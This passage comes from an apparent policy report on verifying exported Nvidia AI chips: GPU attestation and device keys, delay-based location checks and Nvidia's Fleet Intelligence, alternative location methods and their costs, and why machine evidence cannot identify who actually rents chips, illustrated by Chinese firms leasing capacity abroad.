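Hopper's eight-GPU setup uses a separate mode called Protected PCIe. Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches that join them. The B200 gained its eight-GPU mode more recently; in August 2025, each protected virtual machine could have only one B200.

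In the current design, if any GPU in a server is in confidential-computing mode, all of them must be. A virtual machine that uses several GPUs must have all the GPUs in the server. This would make allocation records simpler, because one server would correspond to one account. When each virtual machine has a single GPU, up to eight tenants could share a server, and the record would have to list each GPU's device key separately.

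Nvidia's list of supported systems stops at eight GPUs, so it excludes larger racks such as the 32 that Indosat bought, which held about 72 chips each. Big training runs use thousands of chips in many servers. Their clusters commonly use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards exchange data with a GPU's memory directly instead of sending everything through the CPU. As of August 2025, the mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA. Some of the parts needed to verify a whole cluster do exist, though. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar attestation for the company's network cards and its newest switch chip.

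Running a finished model in this mode slows it down less. Nvidia ran a large language model on its B300 system with the protection on and off, and found that the protection reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. The test did not cover training. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is near the favorable end of the measured range.

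Many operators don't use confidential-computing mode, so it matters whether a GPU can sign a report without it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, which is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, runs integrity checks through NRAS daily or on demand. A small program on each server collects the evidence. The checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, and Nvidia's *DEB Installation* guide confirms that they apply to systems outside confidential-computing mode. Hopper GPUs get the monitoring but not the attestation, so the service can't attest an H100 running in ordinary mode, even though engineers have tried delay-based location checks on that chip.

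Fleet Intelligence should also suit bare-metal rentals, in which a customer gets a whole server without the provider's virtual machines. To use confidential-computing mode, such a customer would have to set up its own protected virtual machine. With Fleet Intelligence, a customer with administrator rights could install Nvidia's program directly on a Blackwell server. The GPU's signature would be as good as in confidential-computing mode, but the CPU would provide no matching evidence, so the operator could have altered the rest of the machine without affecting the result.

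Public procedures of this kind seem scarcer for other companies' AI chips. AMD's SEV-SNP produces evidence about a virtual machine on an AMD CPU, which can be paired with an Nvidia GPU, but it does not cover AMD's own Instinct accelerators. Google's guide gives instructions for Nvidia GPUs but not for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Amazon's Nitro system can sign a statement about the software in a rented virtual machine, but the signature comes from Amazon's server hardware rather than from a key in its Trainium AI chips. Google and Amazon run most of their TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centers, so even if the chips signed reports, the same company would be the designer, owner and provider, and the regulator would still be relying on its word.

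Nobody appears to have published the share of installed GPUs that run in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* names companies that use the mode or plan to, including Apple, which will use it for some AI features. The named projects mostly protect finished models or users' data. The share is probably lower among chips used for large training runs, given the limits on cluster size and networking.

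### How firmly the device key identifies a chip

The device key is hard to copy for an attacker who can use only software. It is unique to the chip, it never changes, and only a dedicated security processor inside the GPU can use it. Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses and found several information leaks, but none exposed the device key. In confidential-computing mode, for instance, 1,042 of about 4.2 million register positions on an H100 still returned values to the host, and some message headers crossed the server unencrypted.

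The researchers could examine only part of the system because only the GPU's kernel driver was open source. Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations differ on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to users, but it is one more detail that a foreign government would have to take on trust.

The device number in the token also differs from the serial number that export inspectors now look for, so officials would need a list that matches the two. Nvidia is best placed to compile one because it certifies each chip's key at manufacture. It could also use its revocation service to revoke a diverted chip's certificate, and the chip would then fail attestation wherever it was. The chip could still do ordinary work, because GPUs outside confidential-computing mode don't have to pass attestation before they run.

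Physical access is a more serious problem. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers with physical access have defeated some of the attestation used in protected computing. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protections. AMD (2025) said it plans no mitigation for the same reason. Nvidia also excludes some advanced physical attacks on the GPU, which it considers highly impractical.

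A bank that rents from a large cloud company can accept these exclusions more easily than an export-control agency can. The bank mainly fears intruders and dishonest administrators, and the cloud company would lose a lot of business if it attacked its own customers. The agency may be dealing with an operator that owns the servers, keeps them in its own building for years and wants to deceive it. Attestation works well against a reseller with dummy servers or a provider that substitutes an older model, but against a capable operator that holds the hardware, it needs to be combined with checks outside the chip, such as site inspections.

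### Recognizing a chip without Nvidia's key

Many rented GPUs don't give their tenants access to attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes recognizing these GPUs by their timing. A GPU has many processing units that fetch data from shared memory, and the time this takes varies slightly with a unit's position on the chip. A program that any tenant can run measures the delay from every unit to a set of memory locations, and the resulting grid of numbers is the chip's fingerprint. The program summarizes the measurements in a small "topology certificate", together with network timings that put a rough limit on the chip's location.

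The study covered five rented GPUs, each a different model: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. To test whether a fingerprint stays the same, the study ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured its fingerprint 358 times. The fingerprint typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average delay, and every measurement was almost perfectly correlated with the first.

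To test whether fingerprints differ between chips, researchers compared the RTX 5090, which has 170 processing units, with the RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. For every unit, the most similar timing profile among the other 357 came from the same chip.

However, all 358 profiles came from two chips, and these were different products that could be told apart by counting their processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can separate two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim. An inspector in Osaka would face 5,000 B200s, and the study doesn't estimate how often the method would mistake one for another, or fail to recognize the same one after a month or a move to a different server.

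The method looks more promising for checking a GPU's model. The V100's processing units showed no division into groups, while the H200's split into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74. The delay for reaching the other group's part of the memory was 31 cycles on the H200 and 30 on the B200. A provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble producing the right pattern. Only one chip of each model was tested, though, so this use has no error rate either.

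A topology certificate also lacks a secret key. Its hashes show whether the data has changed since the certificate was made, but anyone can compute a hash, including a provider that has recorded a different chip's timings or made them up. A regulator that received a certificate from a provider would therefore still have to trust the provider. A tenant who runs the program is in a better position, although the provider still controls the server. Alpay and Alpay consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger where it is available. Their method might be most useful to someone renting a Hopper GPU in its ordinary mode, who has no signed report to check.

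## How does a delay-based location check work, and how well?

Nvidia's attestation token does not contain a chip's location, but a verifier can roughly locate the chip by timing how long a signed answer takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. Researchers have located computers on the internet this way since the early 2000s. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using the method on exported AI chips.

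### From delay to distance

A landmark server sends the chip a message, starts a timer, and stops it when the answer arrives. In that time, the signal has gone to the chip and back, and the chip has prepared its answer. Subtracting the preparation time and halving the rest gives the longest time the signal can have spent going one way. Multiplying this by the signal's speed gives a limit on the distance:

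distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 5 milliseconds. Even if the chip spent no time preparing the answer, the chip is within about 500 km. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is some 2,600 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. To rule out the rest of China as well, an official would need a stricter limit of less than 20 milliseconds, because the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore.

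The result is a maximum distance because any extra delay, whether from a detour, a queue at a router or a slow reply, makes the chip seem farther away than it is.

A circle with a 500 km radius around Singapore also contains much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra, so the check rules out China but doesn't confirm that the chip is in Singapore. A second landmark server would help narrow the area. If the chip answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it would be within 100 km of that city. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip would be in Malaysia. Each server's measurement defines a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. Servers on different sides of the chip usually narrow the area most.

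The 100 km per millisecond figure assumes the signal travels through ordinary fiber. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at nearly 300,000 km per second, which would allow 150 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 5-millisecond answer could have come from 750 km away, and an answer from Hong Kong would still take more than 17 milliseconds. Nobody can beat a limit based on this higher speed. But when IAPS applied that limit to real response times, it concluded that the check might fail to clear a chip more than half the time, even when the chip was fairly close to the landmark server.

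### Why the answer needs a signature

An unsigned reply doesn't identify the device that sent it. Any computer in Singapore could send one in 5 milliseconds, including one the operator put there for this purpose. The landmark server therefore sends a nonce, and the chip returns it with a signature that depends on its device key. The delay then puts an upper limit on the distance between the server and whatever holds the key.

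The GPU has to sign while the timer is running. If a server answered the timed message at once and delivered the GPU's signature a second later, the delay would locate only the server. The signature would still identify the GPU, but the GPU could be anywhere, because a signal in fiber can travel to the other side of the world and back several times in one second.

A GPU also depends on the server's CPU to pass its messages to the network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design paper that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, says that the CPU should only relay messages the accelerator has signed and must not be able to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely. The paper notes that newer products with a CPU and GPU side by side offer more protection, since the two cannot be far apart.

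A delay-based check assumes the key is still inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access might extract it, and proposes identifying the GPU by its hardware characteristics during the check instead. The method recognized previously seen GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

### Detours, slow signing and false alarms

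Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes data sent from Moscow to a website hosted in New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Some delays have little to do with distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is around nine times as far away. That delay gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

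IAPS gives an example using real response times between data centers. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server. The true distance is roughly 400 km, but the result is good enough to rule out China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka, the signal would have taken 24.24 milliseconds, for a maximum distance of 4,848 km. That would not have proved the chip was in China, but the failure to rule China out would have given an official a reason to investigate.

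An honest owner can get the same result if traffic takes a long detour or the chip signs slowly. Suppose a chip in Singapore needs 20 to 25 milliseconds to sign, and the network adds 5. A slow answer would arrive after 30 milliseconds, giving a maximum distance of 3,000 km. The check could not rule out Hong Kong and would raise a false alarm. If the verifier knows that the chip never signs in less than 20 milliseconds, it can subtract that time and reduce the maximum distance to 1,000 km.

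If the verifier subtracted the slower time of 25 milliseconds when the chip had signed in 20, it would remove 5 milliseconds of real travel time and could place the chip up to 500 km too close. Detours and slow signing cause false alarms, but the check can also produce false passes if the verifier subtracts more than the fastest possible signing time. A chip that always takes 20 milliseconds to sign is therefore easier to locate than one that takes anywhere from 1 to 20.

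Repeating the measurement prevents many false alarms. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest of many responses gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row from each landmark server and flagging a chip only if suspicious results persist over hours or days.

The paper also proposes calibration, in which landmark servers at known locations measure the delays between one another. The system then draws a curve that relates delay to distance, with about 95 percent of the observed distances below it. This gives a smaller area than the speed-of-light limit does, because it allows for typical detours. But the other 5 percent or so of distances were greater than the curve allowed, so a calibrated result is an estimate that can place a chip too close to a landmark. It seems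 better suited to choosing which sites to inspect than to proving a violation.

### Tests on real hardware

Avellar and Grunewald mention in one sentence the rudimentary version that engineers built for the H100, and they give no design, distances or error rate. The prototype supports the claim that an existing chip can take part in such a check, but it provides no evidence about accuracy.

Alpay and Alpay, who measured the timing fingerprints described in the previous section, also tested whether network delays could confirm where rented GPUs were. They first tested a server that its provider listed as being in Sofia, Bulgaria. They tried 48 reference points at known locations and obtained response times between the server and 30 of them. The smallest of the resulting circles had a radius of 3,168 km.

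Alpay and Alpay then checked whether the measurements could rule out decoys, which are false locations that a dishonest provider might have claimed. The measurements ruled out nine, including Tokyo, Mumbai and New York, but not Reykjavik. The paper reports this as 9 out of 11, although its table lists only ten decoys and the true location. On either count, the test showed only roughly which part of the world the server was in.

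The test of the B200 used more reference points. RIPE Atlas is a worldwide network of small measuring devices, or probes, with published locations. Alpay and Alpay had the probes time their connections to an open port on the rented server, and 169 of them got an answer. One reported a delay of less than a millisecond from a registered location too far away for that to be physically possible, so Alpay and Alpay concluded that the location was wrong and discarded the probe. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data center its provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest probe got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server was at most 79 km from it.

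A similar test of a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, used 167 probes and also ruled out all 11 decoys, but it placed the server only within 270 km of its stated location. The nearest useful probe was farther away, and its circle had a radius of 298 km. The two tests used almost the same number of probes, so the difference suggests that one landmark server near the data center is more useful than many distant ones.

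These results are encouraging for country-level checks, but export officials face a harder problem than the one tested. The probes timed the server's network connection, and the GPU did not sign anything while the timer was running. Alpay and Alpay measured the GPU's fingerprint separately and combined the two results in a certificate. The provider also wasn't trying to mislead them. In the Sofia test, nearly all the decoys were on other continents, so they were easier to reject than a location just across a border.

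The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites larger academic studies of ordinary networked computers. One located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another reached similar precision in the United States using 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy for AI chips at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At that precision, the check could usually identify the country a chip is in but could not reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city.

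### Where the check is weak

The check cannot detect a diversion in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, because only installed and connected chips can answer. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline after it arrives. But a missing answer may instead mean that a server has failed or a firewall has blocked the message, so the rules would have to state how long a chip may go without answering before its owner must explain.

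An operator could also interfere with the network path. Adding delay makes a chip seem farther away, which widens the area where it could be and may look suspicious. Providing a faster path than the calibration assumed could make the chip seem closer than it is, though the speed of light still sets a limit. Someone who controlled a landmark server could report false times. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of where each chip should be, along with many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. The register would force an operator to imitate one particular location rather than any permitted one.

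IAPS expects these weaknesses to matter most when the operator is a state that doesn't mind being caught. A company that depends on its reputation with regulators would probably not risk manipulating the measurements. IAPS compares the check to an email spam filter, which is useful because it stops most careless attempts, though it misses skilled ones. The comparison works for export control, where officials can follow up a suspicious result with other evidence, but less well for a treaty.

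### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a location check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it introduced in 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds from outside the United States. The company describes it as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia says the service now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, as many as in 20 clusters the size of Datasection's in Osaka. The announcement doesn't include the total number of GPUs in use, so readers can't calculate from it what share the service covers.

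The service collects technical data from each server and measures communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia runs the servers at the other end and uses the delays to estimate where a chip is. The landmark server in Singapore works on the same principle, but here the manufacturer is the verifier. In its announcement, Nvidia does not state how many of these servers it runs, how accurate the results are, or how long a delay must be for a chip to fail the check.

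Fleet Intelligence also cannot attest older Hopper GPUs. For a neocloud with H100s, it could apparently time the server's answers but could not tie them to a particular chip's device key. Many neoclouds bought H100s and H200s before Blackwell was available, so this could leave out a large number of chips.

The operator also installs the monitoring program and controls the server it runs on. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) object in *5G CATS* that the operator can therefore disable or remove the program. Switching it off meant little when the service was voluntary, but under a mandate the operator would at least need to explain a gap in the record, provided that Nvidia looked for gaps and acted on them.

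Nvidia's main leverage is over providers that want more chips or a formal relationship with it. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, according to a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the new measures to affect Nvidia's sales partners, especially those in Malaysia and Singapore. A provider that bought its chips from a reseller and doesn't plan to buy more would have less reason to comply.

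Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, named the GPU generations it covers, or explained what will happen to a provider that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive the data outside an audit. The announcement doesn't define "neocloud", so it is unclear whether the requirement would cover a telecoms company such as Indosat that rents out chips alongside its main business. Because the requirement is for non-US providers, an American neocloud with a data center in Malaysia appears to be exempt.

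Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. This is sensible because visits can cover the older and disconnected chips that the software misses.

### Is a location check feasible?

Industry opponents of the Chip Security Act have called its location checks "potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with Representative Foster's account that Nvidia privately told him the tracking was technically feasible.

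By May 2025, Nvidia had also publicly acknowledged that it could develop a way for its products to send out a small amount of data, including their location and configuration, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The article quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, who once worked on firmware at Intel. He thought the change would take little work because the chips already have the necessary hardware. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also says Nvidia agrees that it can provide a software-based check.

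Fleet Intelligence has largely settled whether Nvidia can build such a system, since the company now plans to make its customers use one. The remaining dispute is about how easily it could be fooled. Nvidia has argued that location checks are not foolproof, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The foundation supports the bill but accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones designed into the chip, which it says would probably need considerable further research.

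Both sides can therefore be right about different systems. A check that catches careless smugglers is feasible now on recent chips, but nobody has shown that a check can reliably locate a chip whose owner has money, technical skill and years of physical access. "Potentially infeasible" would fairly describe a foolproof check, but it seems too strong as an objection to the bill, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

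### Other ways to locate a chip

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares location methods on four criteria: whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four, as co-author Jacob Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*). All the other methods CSET reviewed fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

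GPS is far more accurate than a delay-based check, since a receiver can find its position to within about 3 meters in good conditions. But GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS reports that researchers built equipment to fake them for about $200. The chip would also be reporting its own position, so the verifier would have to trust the equipment around it.

Site inspections can confirm which rack a chip is in and check that the equipment works, but they take a lot of labor and are hard to repeat often. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something suspicious. Video inspections cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could substitute AI-generated footage.

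Random returns are a cheaper physical check. An official picks serial numbers at random from a register and tells the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to be too short for the owner to bring diverted chips back from another country. If an owner had diverted 10 percent of its chips and officials requested 20, they would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of picking at least one diverted chip.

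The disruption should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. They rate the method as highly effective, but CSET judges mail-in inspections, which appear to be the same idea, insufficiently secure. One reason for doubt is that an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff could largely prevent this by installing the returned chip in a server and having it sign a nonce, but each post would then need suitable equipment.

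Two research proposals would build the location check into the hardware. One, by Rajaraman and colleagues, would put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. The radio would exchange signed messages with a base station at the approved site without going through the operator's server. Each successful check would give the chip a short lease, and the chip would stop computing if the lease ran out.

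The design aims to make all honest answers take almost the same time, because any variation forces the verifier to accept slower answers. In simulations, the slowest honest answers that the verifier had to accept took 2.60 milliseconds longer than the fastest. By the formula above, that equals 260 km of uncertainty. The simulated verifier rejected every answer that an attacker forwarded from 300 km away. Each simulation had only one chip and no other traffic, whereas a real base station might serve thousands of chips.

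An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, would send the timed signals over the power line. Electrical noise makes the timing less precise. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that its published model assumes signals never queue. They calculate that, against an attacker 3,000 km away, the 5G verifier could be up to 1,410 km from the chip, and the PowerCATS verifier up to 619 km. Both proposals require new hardware, so neither would help with chips already in data centers.

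| Method | Precision | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | About 32 km at best | Offline chips and manipulated network paths | Yes |
| Site inspection | The individual rack | Labor and staged equipment | Yes |
| GPS | About 3 meters in good conditions | Fake signals and poor indoor reception | No |
| Random return | Roughly the country | Substituted chips or labels | No |
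| 5G radio in the GPU package | About 300 km in simulation | New hardware, and no physical test | Not rated |
| Power-line signals | Less precise than 5G in the same comparison | Electrical noise, new hardware | Not rated |

### What it would cost

Published estimates for a delay-based system differ considerably. In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting one up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. It assumed that at most several dozen landmark servers would be needed to keep chips out of restricted countries. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so running 50 would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year.

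In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald, also writing for IAPS, put the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They credit these figures to the 2024 report, whose own total is much lower. A larger network could account for part of the difference. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. At the 2024 prices, 500 servers would cost about $1 million to $3.3 million a year, which overlaps with the low end of the newer range.

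Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the price of the chips. If the system covered only the 100,000 GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence, $12.5 million a year would come to $125 per GPU, while Indosat's racks cost about $43,000 per chip. The estimates do not seem to include the cost of investigating suspicious results, which would depend on how many false alarms the system produced.

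CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips delay-based checks and site inspections would find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more per dollar in any scenario. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up leads from delay-based checks, and it expects the delay-based method's cost advantage to grow as companies deploy more chips.

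## Why does a verified machine not reveal its user?

Attestation and location checks establish facts about a device key, while a KYC check uses documents to establish facts about a legal person. Nobody can compute a company's identity from the key. A regulator with both sets of facts still needs someone to vouch that a particular company used the chip with that key between particular dates.

A signed statement about who is using a machine can still be false. If a provider signs a record assigning 500 chips to a Singapore startup, the signature would be valid even if someone else were using the chips, though officials can hold the provider responsible if it lied.

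Nvidia can vouch for a chip because it installs the device key itself. But it certifies the key before the first sale, when the chip has no tenant, and the tenant may later change every hour. Customers can have their own keys, but a key doesn't identify its holder until someone checks the holder's documents, and an employee can still lend it to a stranger.

Avellar and Grunewald rely on a chip's own signature to check its location. But to check who uses the chip and for what, they rely on company registers, customers' declarations, billing records and providers' logs, which they acknowledge people could falsify.

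### Seven parties behind one chip

"The user" of a chip can mean several parties. In June 2025, the British neocloud Nscale signed a $105 million loan agreement to finance 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips at its data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement names a cloud services contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. Nscale filed the agreement with US regulators while preparing to sell shares in New York. Neither the agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as Dina reports in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026). The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it brought in nearly three-quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales.

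Nscale operates the data center and apparently owns the chips, while Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary, holds the account. The person logged in could be an engineer at Spring, at ByteDance or at a contractor. ByteDance probably decides what to train and receives the result, but a subsidiary can also work for outside clients.

| Party | What a machine could show | What takes records or investigation |
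|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | A device number to look up | Who bought the chip, and whether they resold it |
| Data-center operator | Rough location and network address | Who runs the building and the servers |
| Account holder | That someone used a key registered to the account | Which company the account belongs to |
| Person logged in | Which password or security key opened the session | Whether its rightful holder was using it |
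| Party directing the work | Almost nothing | Contracts, messages, interviews with staff |
| Beneficiary | The first place the server sent its output | Who received the output after that |
| Ultimate parent | Nothing | Company registers and ownership research |

The November rule depends largely on the parties that a machine provides the least evidence about. A server holds no physical trace of where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also covers computing power supplied "to or for" such a company, so officials may need to know whom the work was for as well as who held the account.

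Beneficiaries are hard to trace because a trained model is a set of files that anyone can copy. People in the data-center business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them at home, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Once a company has copied a model to China, the chips that trained it can't show who is using it.

A company's ownership can stay unclear even after long research. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used corporate and trade records to study Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Attestation of every chip Megaspeed imported would not have made that finding more certain.

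A location check would have been more useful in a related case. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. If those chips had answered a landmark server, the delay in their replies could have shown that they were not in Southeast Asia.

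### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

Chinese companies have rented restricted chips for years. Employees of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the United States sanctioned in 2019, told the Financial Times that it rented Nvidia A100s because it couldn't buy them. They described renting as expensive but workable, according to ForkLog's *Media*. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both American companies offered Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. The Information reported that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*.

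In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. Because the engineers brought the data with them, the data center's network logs might not have shown any large transfer from China.

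ByteDance's rental in Norway was about the same size. By the November rule's measure, 2,304 B200s have nearly 83 million TPP, or almost seven times the threshold. The rule did not yet exist, and the Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal.

Nscale's later deals are larger. The Financial Times put Nscale's leases with Chinese customers at about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to rent about 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, in Indonesia, and that ByteDance's leases cover Iceland and Norway. At this size, the Tencent deal would presumably need a license unless the chips were for recommender systems.

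US officials had started looking into such rentals before the rule. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained models on GB300s in Thailand. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that in August the enforcement arm of BIS was making one list of countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely and another of countries with smuggling markets.

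Three unnamed people told Reuters that some Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity abroad as the rule approached, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of about a million H100s, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The estimate is hard to check because nobody keeps a public register of rentals.

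Before November, chips in Johor, Malaysia, could be "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). But according to Wallstreetcn, a company on a US sanctions list still needed permission to rent controlled chips, a rule that seems to have applied to iFlytek. A company also broke the law if it hid its real controller behind a foreign shell company and gave the provider false documents.

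Two customers could therefore have rented neighboring servers on the same terms, one lawfully and the other by fraud. Both customers' chips could have passed authenticity and location checks, as Indosat's could, and an investigator could have found the fraud only in the customers' paperwork.

### What widens the gap

A device key reveals less about the tenant when customers share a chip. An operator can divide one H100 into as many as seven partitions and rent each to a different customer. All seven would use a chip with the same device key, so a record of only the chip and the date would not distinguish them.

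Short rentals cause a similar problem over time. If a provider rents by the hour, 24 tenants could use a chip between two of Fleet Intelligence's daily checks. A provider with 1,000 chips would have to account for 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and each could belong to a different tenant.

When a tenant resells capacity, the provider's allocation record can be accurate and still not name the company the regulator needs to identify. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that actors linked to China reached cloud services through intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. Similar problems arise for the H200 chips that BIS now licenses for China itself, where a location check can establish little about compliance. Licensees must document downstream users and prevent unauthorized remote access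 by third parties. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can verify that licensees do so, because shell companies can hide the beneficiaries and many Chinese firms have both civilian and military ties.

A customer can also spread its work over many small rentals. Members of the institute's working group reasoned that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Under the November rule, that would mean a threshold of 1.2 million TPP, which 76 H100s would exceed. Those chips fit in ten servers, a number many universities and startups could obtain. To connect scattered accounts, providers would also have to compare details such as payment methods and access times, mostly for customers who had done nothing wrong.

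The gap is widest when people use chips through a model interface. A person sends text to an AI company's model and gets text back without having an account on the server. The AI company is the tenant, and it may process dozens of people's requests together on one GPU. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of one of Anthropic's models, which means training a model on that model's answers. If he is right, Moonshot benefited from chips on which Anthropic was the tenant, and only Anthropic's account and usage records could have connected Moonshot to that work. In response, China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and cooperation.

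### When the provider cannot see the work

Confidential-computing mode gives the verifier more evidence about the software around the customer's work, but its encryption means the provider cannot inspect that work to see whether a tenant is training a language model or choosing videos for a shopping site.

The provider would still know the account, the rental period and the bill, and could measure the server's power use from outside. It could use this information to estimate how much computing a tenant had done.

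It would have more trouble establishing the kind of work, which the rule's exception for recommender systems and other restrictions depend on. For example, Americans who provide services for training AI models may already need a license if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organization in an arms-embargoed country. Avellar and Grunewald note that weapons development may not need an unusually large amount of computing, so the bill and the power meter might not reveal it.

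The mode also gives a provider a legitimate reason for not knowing. BIS would find it hard to prove that a provider was deliberately ignorant if it had only offered a standard security feature.

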